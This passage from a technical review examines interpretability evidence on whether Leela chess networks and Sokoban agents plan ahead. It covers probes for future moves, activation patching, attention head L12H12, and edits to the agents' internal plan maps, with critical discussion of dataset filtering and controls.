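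These results leave most of the interesting explanations open. An agent that improves with time might be comparing several plans, repairing a single one, or extending a route by local rules until it reaches a target. Failures are just as ambiguous, since human players who certainly calculate also miss long mates. The p.b. test came closest to separating the explanations because it compared two outputs of the same network. But the value head has its own training target, and information about a future move could influence the choice of move without affecting the estimate of who will win. The explanations differ in what the network represents before it acts, so a record of its moves cannot separate them.

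## Reading future moves from internal activations

Probes are a fairly direct way to find out what these networks represent before they act, but how much of the future a probe could read depends on the game. Sokoban has no randomness and no opponent, so if the agent always takes its preferred action, the level and the contents of its memory determine its whole future. In chess the future also depends on the opponent, so researchers have to pick positions where the best replies are clear.

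### The 3rd move in chess

Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the 3rd move of a puzzle's solution. In one puzzle, a knight moves to g6, a pawn captures, and the 3rd move is rook to h4, checkmate. Given the square where the 1st move lands, which comes from Leela's own output, the probe predicts where the 3rd move will land and then which square that piece will come from.

Write t₁ and t₃ for the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, and h(y) for the 768 activations on square y after a given layer. The first step is

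Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y [ h(y)ᵀ Uᵀ V h(t₁) + c ].

U and V are learned matrices that each reduce 768 activations to 32 numbers. The probe multiplies the two resulting lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives a score for how well square y goes with t₁. The softmax function turns the scores of all 64 squares into probabilities that add up to 1. The learned constant c raises every score equally, so it has no effect on the probabilities. The second step finds the source square s₃ in the same way, with its own matrices and constant:

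Pr(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax_y [ h(y)ᵀ U′ᵀ V′ h(t₃) + c′ ].

During training, this second step receives the true target square. In testing, it has to rely on the first step's prediction.

An attention head compares two squares in much the same way. Jenner and colleagues chose this form after noticing that one head in layer 12 often gives its largest weight to the pair of target squares for the 1st and 3rd moves.

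They trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of their puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. Guessing among 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time, so even a random network preserves some useful information about the position, but most of the 92% must come from something Leela learned. The paper's abstract gives 92% as the accuracy for the move, but the probe predicted only the target square. A complete move also needs the correct source square, so the accuracy for complete moves can't be higher than 92%.

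The figure is this high only because of how Jenner and colleagues chose the puzzles. They started with 900,000 from Lichess and kept 22,500. Leela had to assign at least 50% probability to each of the player's moves in the solution, so the later moves were ones Leela would itself play on reaching those positions. The much weaker network that they also used to choose corruptions had to assign each of those moves no more than 10%, which removed the easy puzzles. The weak network also had to assign at least 50% to the opponent's first reply, as a sign that the reply was obvious. Without this last condition, the task could be impossible, because if Black had two equally good answers to the knight move, White's next move might depend on which one Black chose, and no probe could predict that from the present position.

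The 92% figure therefore applies to a favourable 2.5% of the original collection, and does not measure how often Leela represents future moves in ordinary play. The filter also changed the mix of tactics. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Jenner and colleagues found generally stronger effects in these same-square puzzles than in the others. The filter also excludes every puzzle Leela gets wrong, including those where the correct move ranks first at a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues studied those puzzles separately.

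### Later moves and the opponent's replies

Cruz extended the probes to puzzles with solutions of five or seven moves, grouping them by which moves land on the same square because Leela seems to handle these patterns differently. In one group of seven-move puzzles, the opponent's first reply lands on the same square as the 1st move, and every later move lands on a new square. For this group, the probe's accuracy fell as the moves became more distant, and for the 7th move it was low and only slightly above that of a random network. Cruz concludes that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead, but that the 7th move appears to be near its limit. The probing evidence is weak for the 7th move and considerably stronger for the 3rd and 5th.

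Accuracy rose through the layers but dropped sharply at the last one. Cruz attributes the drop to the network's outputs relying more on the present move than on later ones. This explanation is plausible for the policy head, which needs only the present move's source and target squares.

In five-move puzzles where every move lands on a different square, the probes predicted the target squares of both players' moves with high accuracy, which generally peaked after layer 13. Accuracy on the first two moves was also fairly high for the random network, so part of the accuracy on those moves probably comes from the position itself. The opponent's 4th move was harder to predict than the player's 5th, even though it comes sooner. Cruz suggests that Leela may represent the opponent's moves less directly or with more uncertainty. The choice of puzzles could also explain the difference, since the filter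 requires only the opponent's first reply to be obvious. By the 4th move, the opponent may have several equally bad options, and the player's winning move may land on the same square whichever one the opponent picks.

Yet when Cruz patched the activations on the squares of the opponent's moves, Leela's preference for the correct move hardly changed. The network might use this information indirectly, in a way that patching one square misses, or it might not use it at all. Jenner and colleagues saw the same result for the 2nd move and suggested another explanation: hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the player's 1st move any worse. Probing cannot show which explanation is correct.

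### Two Sokoban concepts

Bush and colleagues expected a planning agent to store its plan square by square, because what happens to a square in Sokoban depends on its neighbours. They defined two concepts, each of which labels every square as up, down, left, right or never.

The agent approach direction of a square is the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto that square. The box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square. "Never" means the event will not happen again before the level ends.

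Suppose the agent starts to the left of a box in the centre of an open three-by-three area, with a target in the bottom right corner. It pushes the box right, walks up and then right to get above it, and pushes it down onto the target. The table shows the labels before the first action, with each row of the area listed from left to right.

| Row | What is there now | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
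|---|---|---|---|
| Top | floor, floor, floor | never, up, right | never, never, never |
| Middle | agent, box, floor | never, right, down | never, right, down |
| Bottom | floor, floor, target | never, never, never | never, never, never |

The two concepts have the same label on the centre square and the square to its right, because the agent steps onto each by pushing the box off it. The agent walks along the top row without a box, so only the approach direction has arrows there. The target has no arrows, because the box stays there once it arrives. After the first push, both labels on the centre square change to "never", because the agent will not return to it.

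A plan in this form is like a map marked with arrows but no times. Bush and colleagues also looked for a timed list of actions. They trained probes with 10,240 parameters on all the activations in a layer to predict the agent's action at each of the next ten steps. These probes did slightly better than controls that saw only the board. The map describes the agent's internal state much better than a timed list does.

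### How well the probes read the map

For the two map concepts, Bush and colleagues trained probes on each layer's memory after the last tick of a step. They used 3,000 levels for training and 1,000 unseen levels for testing. In addition to the one-square probes, which have 160 parameters, they trained probes with 1,440 parameters that used the 3×3 block around each square.

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because nothing will happen on most squares. Their published scores imply that about nine squares in ten have the label "never" for box pushes, so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right about 90% of the time. They therefore used the macro F1 score. For each label, precision P is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, recall R is the share of squares with that label that the probe labels correctly, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Macro F1 is the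 unweighted average over the five labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The always-"never" probe would score about 95% on that label and zero on the other four, for a macro F1 of about 19%.

Averaging the scores they report for each label gives these results:

| Concept | Probe sees | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Control on the raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | One square | 80% | 86% | 85% | 23% |
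| Agent approach direction | 3×3 block | 88% | 89% | 90% | 46% |
| Box push direction | One square | 87% | 93% | 87% | 25% |
| Box push direction | 3×3 block | 94% | 95% | 94% | 52% |

Adding the neighbouring squares to the input roughly doubles the control's score but raises the scores of the probes on the agent by at most eight points. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent stores the information about a square mainly at that square. The control is rather weak, though, because one square of the raw board shows only whether it contains a wall, a box and so on, whereas the network's activations at that square can combine information from the whole level. Part of the gap between the control and the agent might therefore appear in any network that mixes information across the board. A copy of the agent with random weights, like the control for Leela, would be a stricter comparison.

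Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar map in the FAR.AI agent. Their box-direction probe took 192 numbers per square as input, drawn from all three layers. They trained and tested it on levels from the hard set, leaving out the first five steps of each level because the plan was still forming. The probe's F1 was 86.4%, but they calculated the score differently, so it isn't directly comparable with the table above. It predicted at least 90% of box moves correctly 50 steps before the agent made them. This is a much longer horizon than anyone has found in Leela, but long predictions are easier in Sokoban because no opponent can interfere and the agent only has to keep to its route.

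Both groups could read box movements more reliably than the agent's own steps. Bush and colleagues saw the same pattern in individual plans, where most errors were in the agent's walking between pushes and the overall shape of the route was usually right. They suspect that the agent mainly works out where the boxes should go, then fills in its own movements where needed.

### Plans improve from tick to tick

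If the network builds its plan gradually, the map should become more accurate as the network runs longer. Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps (15 ticks) at the start of each of 1,000 levels and applied the one-square probes after every tick. The macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both concepts in all three layers. Some early improvement is unavoidable because the agent's memory contains nothing about the level at the start, but later gains must come from further processing. The FAR.AI agent's plan also improves during thinking steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that the chains of arrows leading away from the boxes got longer.

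Bush and colleagues connected this growth to behaviour using specially designed levels. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end, and another target in the entrance with a box next to it. The obvious first move is to push the nearby box onto the nearby target, but this blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent should manage to avoid this mistake only if its plan takes the far end into account. It solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps when the corridors were two squares long, but needed three thinking steps to do so when they were 14 squares long.

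The decoded maps suggest why. In the examples with the longest corridors, the agent's planned path at first leads straight into the nearby box. During the thinking steps, a second path grows backward from the far end of the corridor, a few squares at a time. Once this path reaches the entrance, the first part of the plan changes, and the agent pushes the nearby box out of the way. This is the clearest evidence linking extra time to a growing plan and a better decision, though the levels are artificial and the maps come from only five of them.

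### The map and the benefit of thinking appear together

Bush and colleagues also examined when these abilities emerge. They saved a copy of the agent every million training steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes for each copy. They counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each copy solved with five thinking steps than without them. Copies with higher probe scores gained more from the thinking steps, and the gain became reliable only once the probes decoded both concepts well.

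A correlation like this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because many abilities improve together early in training. The labels also record what the agent goes on to do, and a barely trained agent probably behaves erratically, so its future actions would be hard to predict from any internal state. Rising scores could therefore partly reflect more regular behaviour. In a second, more specific comparison, copies whose maps improved more between the first and the 15th tick also tended to solve more additional levels with thinking steps, as we would expect if the extra levels came from better plans.

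### Routes that grow from both ends

To see how a plan forms, Bush and colleagues drew the decoded box routes tick by tick, or step by step, in levels they had designed for clarity. Some routes extend from a box toward a target, others extend from a target back toward a box, and sometimes the two meet in the middle. The researchers compare this to bidirectional search, a classical method that works from the start and the goal at once, except that here many routes can grow during the same tick.

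The routes also change when they would not work. In one level, the agent first plans to push a box along the shortest route, down a corridor to the nearest target. But the box would block the corridor, and the agent could never reach the side it would have to push from next. Within a few ticks, the arrows through the corridor disappear and a longer route replaces them. In another level, the agent at first plans to push two boxes to the same target. One of them can't reach any other target, and the agent soon picks a different target for the other box.

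Bush and colleagues then tested the network in situations that never occur in training. When they removed the agent from the board, the network still drew routes from boxes to targets, although in some levels the plan later vanished for no clear reason. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network found a way around it in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three examples out of five. They suggest the network may treat some routes as finished and stop working on them.

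This evidence is qualitative, as they acknowledge. They show five examples of each pattern and do not count how often it occurs in ordinary levels. The drawings also don't show whether a route disappears because it failed some kind of evaluation or because a simple local rule let one set of arrows overwrite another. The one-square probe can't show two competing arrows on the same square, because it outputs only one label per square. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw their agent's plan for a box change during a level, but found no sign that the network represented several plans at once. FAR.AI's later analysis of path channels examines the rules themselves.

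### What a probe cannot establish

A probe may succeed by reading something other than the quantity it was trained to predict. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one to predict the agent's own estimate of its future reward. With access to a whole layer, it explained between 97.7% and 99.7% of the variation. A probe given only each channel's average over the board did nearly as well, at 95.2% to 99.5%. They think both were probably counting the squares the agent was going to step on, which almost determines the reward because every step carries the same penalty. The high accuracy may therefore not be evidence that the network evaluates its plans. When they applied the probe to individual squares to look for the values of different plans, they found no pattern matching those values.

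The probes for timed actions have a similar problem. Bush and colleagues suggest these probes had modest success because a probe can partly infer the next few actions from the arrows on the map, even if the network stores no timed list. In chess, the activations on h4 might record that a rook could give check from there, without recording that this move comes after the pawn capture. A probe would learn to use that feature if it often coincided with the 3rd move. The 92% accuracy is unlikely to come from one crude feature alone, but several combined might explain much of it.

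A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because all these probes are simple by design and can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. The weak results for timed actions are therefore evidence only against a list that a linear probe could read.

A probe may be able to read a concept that has little influence on behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to predict the FAR.AI agent's own future movements with an F1 of 72.3%, but editing the activations along the directions this probe had learned rarely changed what the agent did. The same kind of edit with the box-direction probe often changed the agent's behaviour.

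## Interventions on the chess network

The most direct test of whether Leela uses its representation of the 3rd move would be to edit the activations along the directions a probe has learned, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with their Sokoban agent. In Leela, the result is hard to interpret. Erik Jenner said in an interview (*38.3*, an episode of the podcast AXRP; Filan, 2024) that subtracting the probe's direction often spoils Leela's play, but random changes to the activations do about as much harm. His team also had no edit that made Leela choose a specific alternative move. The causal evidence in chess therefore comes from interventions that don't use the probe. Jenner and colleagues swapped the activations on one square, or cut the connection between two squares, and compared the damage with that of similar interventions elsewhere.

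### Choosing the puzzles and altering the boards

Lichess generates its puzzles automatically from games between humans. In each puzzle, only one move preserves the player's advantage. Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 of these puzzles using Little Demon 2, a network with 390,000 parameters, as a rough measure of what simple judgement can achieve.

The altered boards used for activation patching were meant to ruin the puzzle's solution in a way that isn't obvious. The table gives the exact tests for the puzzles and the altered boards.

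| Applies to | Network | Test | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | Little Demon 2 | Gives each of the player's moves at most 10% | Removes easy puzzles |
| Puzzle | Leela | Gives each of the player's moves at least 50% | Leaves a known line to look for |
| Puzzle | Little Demon 2 | Gives the opponent's first reply at least 50% | Makes the player's next move predictable |
| Altered board | Leela | Gives the original best move less than 10% | Ensures that the change matters |
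| Altered board | Little Demon 2 | Log odds of that move fall by at most 0.2 | Rules out obvious changes |
| Altered board | Leela | Chance of winning minus chance of losing rises by at most 0.1 | Rules out changes that create a much better move |

A fall of 0.2 in log odds is tiny, lowering a probability of 10% to about 8%. The researchers chose among the boards that passed by comparing Little Demon 2's outputs using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

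The puzzle with the knight move to g6 illustrates what these tests select. Leela assigns the knight move a probability of at least 50%. Little Demon 2 assigns it at most 10%, perhaps because the move seems to lose a knight to a pawn. The alteration is on h6, between the rook's landing square on the h-file and Black's king. A change there can determine whether the mate works without making the knight move look much different.

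Lichess also rates the difficulty of its puzzles from the results of human players, but Jenner and colleagues preferred the weak network because a puzzle that is hard for humans may not be hard for networks. They chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles, and state that they did not tune them to their experimental results. However, earlier results did influence the decision to filter. In the online announcement of the study, Jenner recalls that experiments on the ordinary puzzles gave noisy results with often small effects, and that the results became cleaner as soon as they discarded the puzzles a weak network could solve. This is a reasonable way to look for a mechanism, but the effect sizes below come from positions where the researchers already had reason to expect large effects.

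Cruz, who reused the dataset, describes the filter slightly differently, giving the weak network's thresholds as 5% for the player's first move and 70% for the reply. The two descriptions can't both be exact, but either filter would select hard puzzles with obvious replies. The main experimental figures are the same in Jenner and colleagues' June 2024 preprint and the published NeurIPS version, which adds results for the value head.

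### Patching the square where the rook will land

In each test, Jenner and colleagues patched the activations for one square after one layer and measured how much the log odds of the correct first move fell.

In the knight puzzle, the square where patching does the most damage changes across the layers. In an early layer it is h6. In the middle layers it is h4, where the rook will land two moves later, and in the late layers it is g6, where the knight lands. The effects on h6 and g6 are expected, because the two boards differ only on h6 and the policy head scores the knight's move using the activations on g6. The effect on h4 does not follow from the design of the network or the choice of alteration.

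The averages over all 22,500 puzzles follow the same sequence. After layer 10, patching the 3rd move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88, with an uncertainty of 0.04. Among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

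This comparison is strict because any of 61 other squares could produce a large effect in each puzzle, against a single target square for the 3rd move. If Leela simply relied on squares near the enemy king or in the centre, some of those 61 squares should often have mattered as much as the target. Jenner made a similar argument to Filan, saying that the 3rd move's target squares were unlikely to be important merely for heuristic reasons.

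The effect on individual puzzles varies a lot around the average. Jenner told Filan that the effects tend to be large where they occur, often cutting a move's probability from 50% or 60% to 10% or less, but that some puzzles show practically no effect even after the filtering. The team examined some of these by hand and could usually find a reason, though Jenner acknowledged that these explanations might not convince readers.

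Jenner and colleagues also measured the effects on the value head, using the log odds of winning instead of the log odds of the correct move, and found a similar overall pattern. On the filtered Lichess puzzles, disturbing the 3rd move's target square affects both Leela's choice of move and its estimate of who is winning. Leela therefore doesn't seem to play these first moves merely because they look natural. This partly addresses the concern raised by the test on composed problems, where Leela often found the first move of a forced win without predicting that it would win.

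Source squares matter much less than target squares for both the 1st and 3rd moves, and Jenner and colleagues don't know why. Cruz later grouped puzzles like the knight puzzle by where the moving pieces started and found no significant difference between the groups. Cruz also noticed that the remaining squares become more important again at the last layer. This effect usually comes from the destination square of Leela's preferred first move on the altered board, so patching at that layer probably promotes a competing move directly and reveals little about look-ahead.

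### One attention entry in head L12H12

After layer 12, the first move's target square replaces the third move's as the most important. If Leela uses information it has computed about the rook on h4 to choose the knight move, that information has to reach g6. Only attention moves information between squares, so Jenner and colleagues patched the outputs of all 360 attention heads, one at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other.

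This head connects squares through a table of 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest entry was the one through which the 1st move's target square draws on the 3rd move's target square. If all entries were equally likely to be the largest, this would happen in about 0.02% of puzzles.

To test whether the connection matters, the researchers set this one entry to zero. In the knight puzzle, it is the entry through which g6 draws on h4. In more than 10% of the puzzles in the dataset, zeroing the entry lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. That is a large effect for one of the roughly 1.5 million attention entries Leela computes for each position. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

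Jenner and colleagues say the head moves information "backward in time", from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. "Time" here means the order of the moves on the board, since Leela processes both squares in the same pass. In puzzles that Leela gets wrong, Sandmann and colleagues later found qualitatively similar effects for this head and for patching.

The result also shows that L12H12 can't be the whole mechanism. In most puzzles, cutting this connection had an effect of less than 1.5, so either the information reached g6 by another route or Leela did not depend on it much. Jenner described to Filan two kinds of reasoning that the connection might serve. Leela might detect a promising mate and search for a move that prepares it, or it might consider several first moves and evaluate each one by its follow-ups. Both would require information to pass from h4 to g6, and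 the experiments do not distinguish them.

Lin and colleagues later found a similar concentration of information in a newer Leela network in ordinary positions. They broke the network's layers down into many simple components and measured how much each one affected Leela's preferred move in 1,000 random positions. The share of the total effect that came from the move's own source and target squares rose with depth and was close to 100% by the last layer. This supports the view that information spread across the board gradually collects where the policy head will read it, but it is not evidence of look-ahead because it concerns the present move. They also describe one position in which their method recovers look-ahead of the kind Jenner and colleagues reported, with more of the intermediate steps.

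### Heads that follow the movement of the pieces

L12H12 brings back information about a future move, but Leela would also need to evaluate that move. Jenner and colleagues looked for this evaluation in "piece movement heads", whose attention resembles the legal moves of one type of piece. In a rook head, for example, each square attends mainly to squares a rook could reach from there. They examined attention tables in random positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. They found at most a handful of queen heads and suspect that Leela handles queens by combining rook and bishop heads. They left out kings because few puzzles begin with a king move, and pawns because different heads seem to handle their ordinary moves and their captures.

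Suppose the 3rd move brings a rook from d4 to h4. Leela could use the rook heads to determine what the rook would attack from there. To block this, the researchers would set to zero every attention entry in those heads that carries information from h4 to another square, except the entry to d4. They would keep that entry so that Leela could still represent the move itself and would lose only its consequences.

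The experiment used only puzzles with solutions longer than three moves, because in shorter puzzles the position after the 3rd move might be easy to evaluate. The knight puzzle, which ends with the rook's mate, illustrates the method but was not part of the experiment. In 60% of the longer puzzles, blocking the consequences of the 3rd move lowered the log odds of the correct 1st move by at least 1.5. Applying the same intervention to the heads for the other piece types had little effect, as did blocking a random square. The effect therefore depends on both the piece and the square, which would be surprising if the intervention only disrupted the network in a general way.

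The effect is far more common than the one for L12H12, but the intervention is also much larger. For a rook, it removes about 1,800 entries across 29 heads, compared with one entry in one head for L12H12. It may also remove more than the consequences of the move. If the piece could travel directly between the target squares of the 3rd and 1st moves, the same heads could carry information back to the 1st move's square, and the intervention would block that information too.

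Jenner and colleagues expect these heads to have many simpler functions too. Lin and colleagues found a clear example in the newer network, in a position where it gives an immediate mate with the queen on h7 a probability of only 28.75%. The mate depends on a white bishop on d3, which protects h7. Three attention components carry this information from d3 to h7, and cutting this connection lowered the probability of the mating move to 23.35%. In another test, the researchers altered the activations on h7 as if a black rook defended the square, and the probability fell to 9.32%. Both tests concern relations between pieces on the present board. A head that follows the movement of a piece therefore does not necessarily perform look-ahead, and the case for look-ahead has to rest on the fact that Leela's output depends on these heads at a square the piece has not yet reached.

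### Where the effects shrink or disappear

The effects were generally much stronger in the 83% of filtered puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, as in the knight puzzle. Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices may matter more to Leela, or that some components they found specialise in sacrifices.

In the other 17% of puzzles, patching, probing and the piece movement heads gave weaker results of the same general kind. For L12H12, however, the main result was reversed, as setting the single entry to zero did less damage than setting the other 4,095 to zero. The difference in the number of entries doesn't fully explain this, because removing the other 4,095 did more damage here than in the dataset as a whole. L12H12 may have a different function in these positions, and probably a less important one, since patching its whole output also had a much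 smaller effect.

When the 1st move and the opponent's reply land on different squares, the reply's square does not seem to take over the role of the 1st move's square. Jenner and colleagues tested this by cutting the connection in L12H12 from the 3rd move's target square to the 2nd move's, which had an even smaller effect than cutting the connection to the 1st move's. The claim that this head carries information back from a future move therefore holds for sacrifices and similar captures, but the evidence does not extend it to tactics in general.

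Patching the square of the opponent's reply has little effect, even when that square is distinct and can be patched separately. A network that calculated move by move might be expected to depend on the reply, since the rook can mate only after the pawn has left the h-file. The effect may be small because the reply is usually obvious in this dataset, as Jenner and colleagues point out. The method may also be responsible, because altering the position changes whether the tactic works, often without changing what the opponent would do. If Black would take the knight on both boards, the activations that represent this reply could be nearly identical, and swapping them would have little effect even if Leela relied on them.

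The selection of puzzles is a more general limitation. The researchers had a sound reason to require one clear reply, but this excludes positions where a player has to prepare for several. Jenner and colleagues claim look-ahead only in certain positions, and in the discussion of the announcement Jenner wrote that, anecdotally, the mechanisms were much less common in random positions. Much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in such ordinary positions, so the interventions can't establish how much look-ahead contributes to its play overall.

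One commenter in that discussion proposed a different explanation for the knight puzzle. Leela might learn that a knight move to g6 often works when Black's king is on h8, a white piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 or a black knight on g2 guards h4. A network that had learned this pattern would still use information about h4, so disturbing that information would still harm its choice of move. The commenter concluded that these methods cannot distinguish look-ahead from recognizing patterns that span several moves.

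This is a good objection to the patching result taken alone. Jenner replied that the two explanations lie on a spectrum, from memorised squares to a fully general algorithm, and that Leela is probably somewhere in the middle. He considered the attention heads the best evidence of generality because they appear to do the same job across a broad range of positions. A network with a separate rule for each combination would have no obvious need to send information about so many of them through L12H12. On this view, researchers can measure how general the mechanism is, and Cruz's study provides much of the relevant evidence.

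### Longer lines and patterns of squares

Cruz extended the experiments to longer lines and sorted the puzzles by where the moves land, numbering the squares in the order they first appear. In the knight puzzle, the knight and the pawn both land on g6, which is square 1, and the rook lands on h4, which is square 2, so the puzzle belongs to the set 112. If all three moves landed on different squares, it would belong to 123. A five-move line might be 11234, where the opponent captures the first piece to move and every later move lands on a new square.

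For lines of three and five moves, Cruz used the dataset of Jenner and colleagues. Lines of seven moves are rarer, so Cruz built a new set of about 2,200 puzzles from the full Lichess collection of four million, using looser rules. The weak network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and the rules set no condition on how it rated the opponent's reply. Cruz analysed every pattern that had at least about 50 puzzles.

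Patching the 5th move's square affected the choice of the 1st move in most five-move patterns, but the size of the effect varied greatly, depending mainly on how the last three moves relate to one another. Cruz describes these moves with letters for the landing squares of the player's move, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move.

| Pattern | What happens | Examples | Effect of patching the last square |
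|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | 112, 11223 | Strong |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 123, 11234 | Moderate |
| ACC | The player captures the piece the opponent has just moved | 122, 11233 | Weak |

This ordering held for the 3rd and 5th moves but only partly for the 7th. There, ACC still had the weakest effect, but AAC and ABC were about equal, and the comparison worked only between lines with the same pattern in their first four moves. All the effects at the 7th move were small, which fits the weak probing results. The looser puzzle selection may have contributed, because some of the longer puzzles were easier for the weak network and Leela may have had less need to look that far ahead.

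L12H12 follows roughly the same ordering. In 11223, where the player gives up a piece twice in a row, the head carries information from the 5th move's square to both the 3rd and the 1st. In 11234 it also connects the 5th move's square to the 1st, but less strongly. A few seven-move patterns show a small direct effect from the 7th move to the 1st. When a line contains the AAC pattern twice, the later occurrence often takes precedence, so in 11223 the head draws mainly on the 5th move rather than the 3rd.

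Some results do not fit the hypothesis. The last three moves of 12334 form an AAC pattern, so L12H12 should draw mainly on the 5th move's square, but it draws on the 3rd move's square. Cruz acknowledges this conflict. Cruz also expected the head to connect the 3rd move to the 1st in 12344 but found no such effect.

Other heads appear to play a similar role in other patterns. In pattern 112, patching L12H12 lowers the log odds by 0.73 on average, the largest effect of any head in the three-move puzzles. In 111, where all three moves land on one square, Leela's output is more sensitive to two heads in layer 11, L11H10 and L11H13. But cutting individual connections in those two heads has little effect, so their function is unclear. No single head has a large effect in 122 or 123. Patching the 3rd move's square still has some effect in 123, so several heads may contribute there.

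Head L12H17 becomes important only in longer lines, where it mostly carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's. Cruz associates it with lines that begin with a capture on the first square and have their 4th and 5th moves on different squares, especially if the 5th returns to the first square. This description seems incomplete, because it doesn't fit 11222 or 12223, which Cruz also lists among the patterns that respond strongly to the head. L13H3 plays a similar but weaker role in lines where the 4th move shares a square with the 3rd or the 5th.

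### Mating lines, and two readings of the patterns

Cruz also separated lines that end in checkmate from lines that win in other ways. L12H12 has a larger role in mating lines, while L12H17 is more important in the others. In some puzzles with a forced mate that was not Leela's first choice, L12H12 still attended mainly to the squares of the mating line. The knight puzzle combines a sacrifice, a forced reply and a mate, so it is close to a best case for the look-ahead evidence.

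This dependence on the type of tactic can count as evidence against look-ahead. A general procedure that plays moves forward and assesses the resulting position should work similarly whether or not two moves share a square, and whether the line ends in mate or wins a queen. Leela seems to have different parts for different kinds of combination, and the best-understood part handles sacrifices that lead to mate. A network that had learned many patterns spanning several moves could well have separate parts like these.

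But Cruz also found that L12H12 responds to the AAC relation at moves 1 to 3, at moves 3 to 5, and to some extent at moves 5 to 7. The relation is the same wherever the squares are on the board. If Leela had memorised whole combinations, we would not expect it to reuse one component at different points in a line, whereas a look-ahead procedure would need a step that connects each of the player's moves to the next and works at any depth. Cruz takes the reuse as a sign of general mechanisms, though the term "pattern-matching mechanisms" is consistent with both readings.

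Specialisation is also compatible with real calculation. Human players usually examine checks and captures first, and a network with only 15 layers might benefit from reserving look-ahead for forcing lines. In an ACC line, the player's next move captures the piece that has just moved, and a simple rule about captures might find that move without look-ahead. The weak effect in these lines would then show that Leela looks ahead where it needs to.

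Differences between the puzzles make it hard to choose between these readings. The filter keeps puzzles that the weak network, Little Demon 2, fails, but it may fail a sacrifice puzzle because giving up a piece looks bad and an ACC puzzle for an unrelated reason. The patterns may therefore differ in how much look-ahead they require as well as in how Leela processes them. Patching can also miss information spread over many squares or heads, as Cruz points out, so a weak effect doesn't show that the information is absent. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot determine whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

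## Interventions on the Sokoban agents

In the Sokoban agents, an experimenter can use a one-square probe's weights to write a new arrow onto the agent's internal map and see whether the agent follows it. This is a more demanding test than those run on Leela, where researchers had no edit that made the network play a specific move of their choice. Both groups tried it on the Sokoban agents, with success rates ranging from 7% to almost 99%. Much of that difference comes from how they set up the tests.

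### Levels with a short and a long route

Bush and colleagues designed levels that the agent can solve by either a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers wanted to make it take the long route.

In "Agent-Shortcut" levels, all the boxes and targets are in one region of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short or a long path. In "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes start next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth box to its target by a short or a long route. The researchers drew 25 levels of each type, then reflected and rotated them to make eight versions of each, for a total of 200 levels per type.

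To write label k on the square (x,y), they added the probe's weights for that label to the 32 numbers the agent's memory holds for the square:

g′(x,y) = g(x,y) + w_k.

A label's score is a weighted sum of the activations, so the edit raises the score of label k by w_k · w_k, whatever the memory contained before.

In one Agent-Shortcut level, the long path begins with a step down. The researchers added the "never" vector for agent approach direction to every square of the short path, which marks them as squares the agent will not step onto. They also added the "down" vector to the first square of the long path. They repeated the "never" edits at every time step but stopped the "down" edit as soon as the agent reached that first square, so the agent had to find the rest of the long path without further directions. In Box-Shortcut levels, they used the vectors for box push direction instead,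 and added the directional vector to the square where the fourth box starts.

An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The researchers edited each layer separately and repeated the experiment with five independently trained probes. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length. The table gives the success rates in percent, with the standard deviation across the five repetitions.

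| Levels | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut | Trained | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 0.0 |
| Agent-Shortcut | Random | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 |
| Box-Shortcut | Trained | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 80.6 ± 2.4 |
| Box-Shortcut | Random | 31.5 ± 13.9 | 30.9 ± 25.8 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The random vectors worked surprisingly well, and their results varied widely. The average and spread reported for layer 3 on the Agent-Shortcut levels imply that at least one of the five random sets succeeded in more than 60% of levels. This is probably because the levels offer only two routes, so any disturbance that puts the agent off the short path leaves only the long one. A success rate of 90% is therefore less impressive here than on a level with many possible routes. The trained vectors still did far better than the random average, and did so consistently.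 The clearest comparison is for box routes at layer 3, where the trained vectors succeeded in 80.6% of levels and the random ones in 4.1%.

Box routes were easiest to change at layer 3, although the one-square probes read them most accurately at layer 2. This may be because layer 3 feeds directly into the final block that chooses the action, so the network has less opportunity to correct an edit there.

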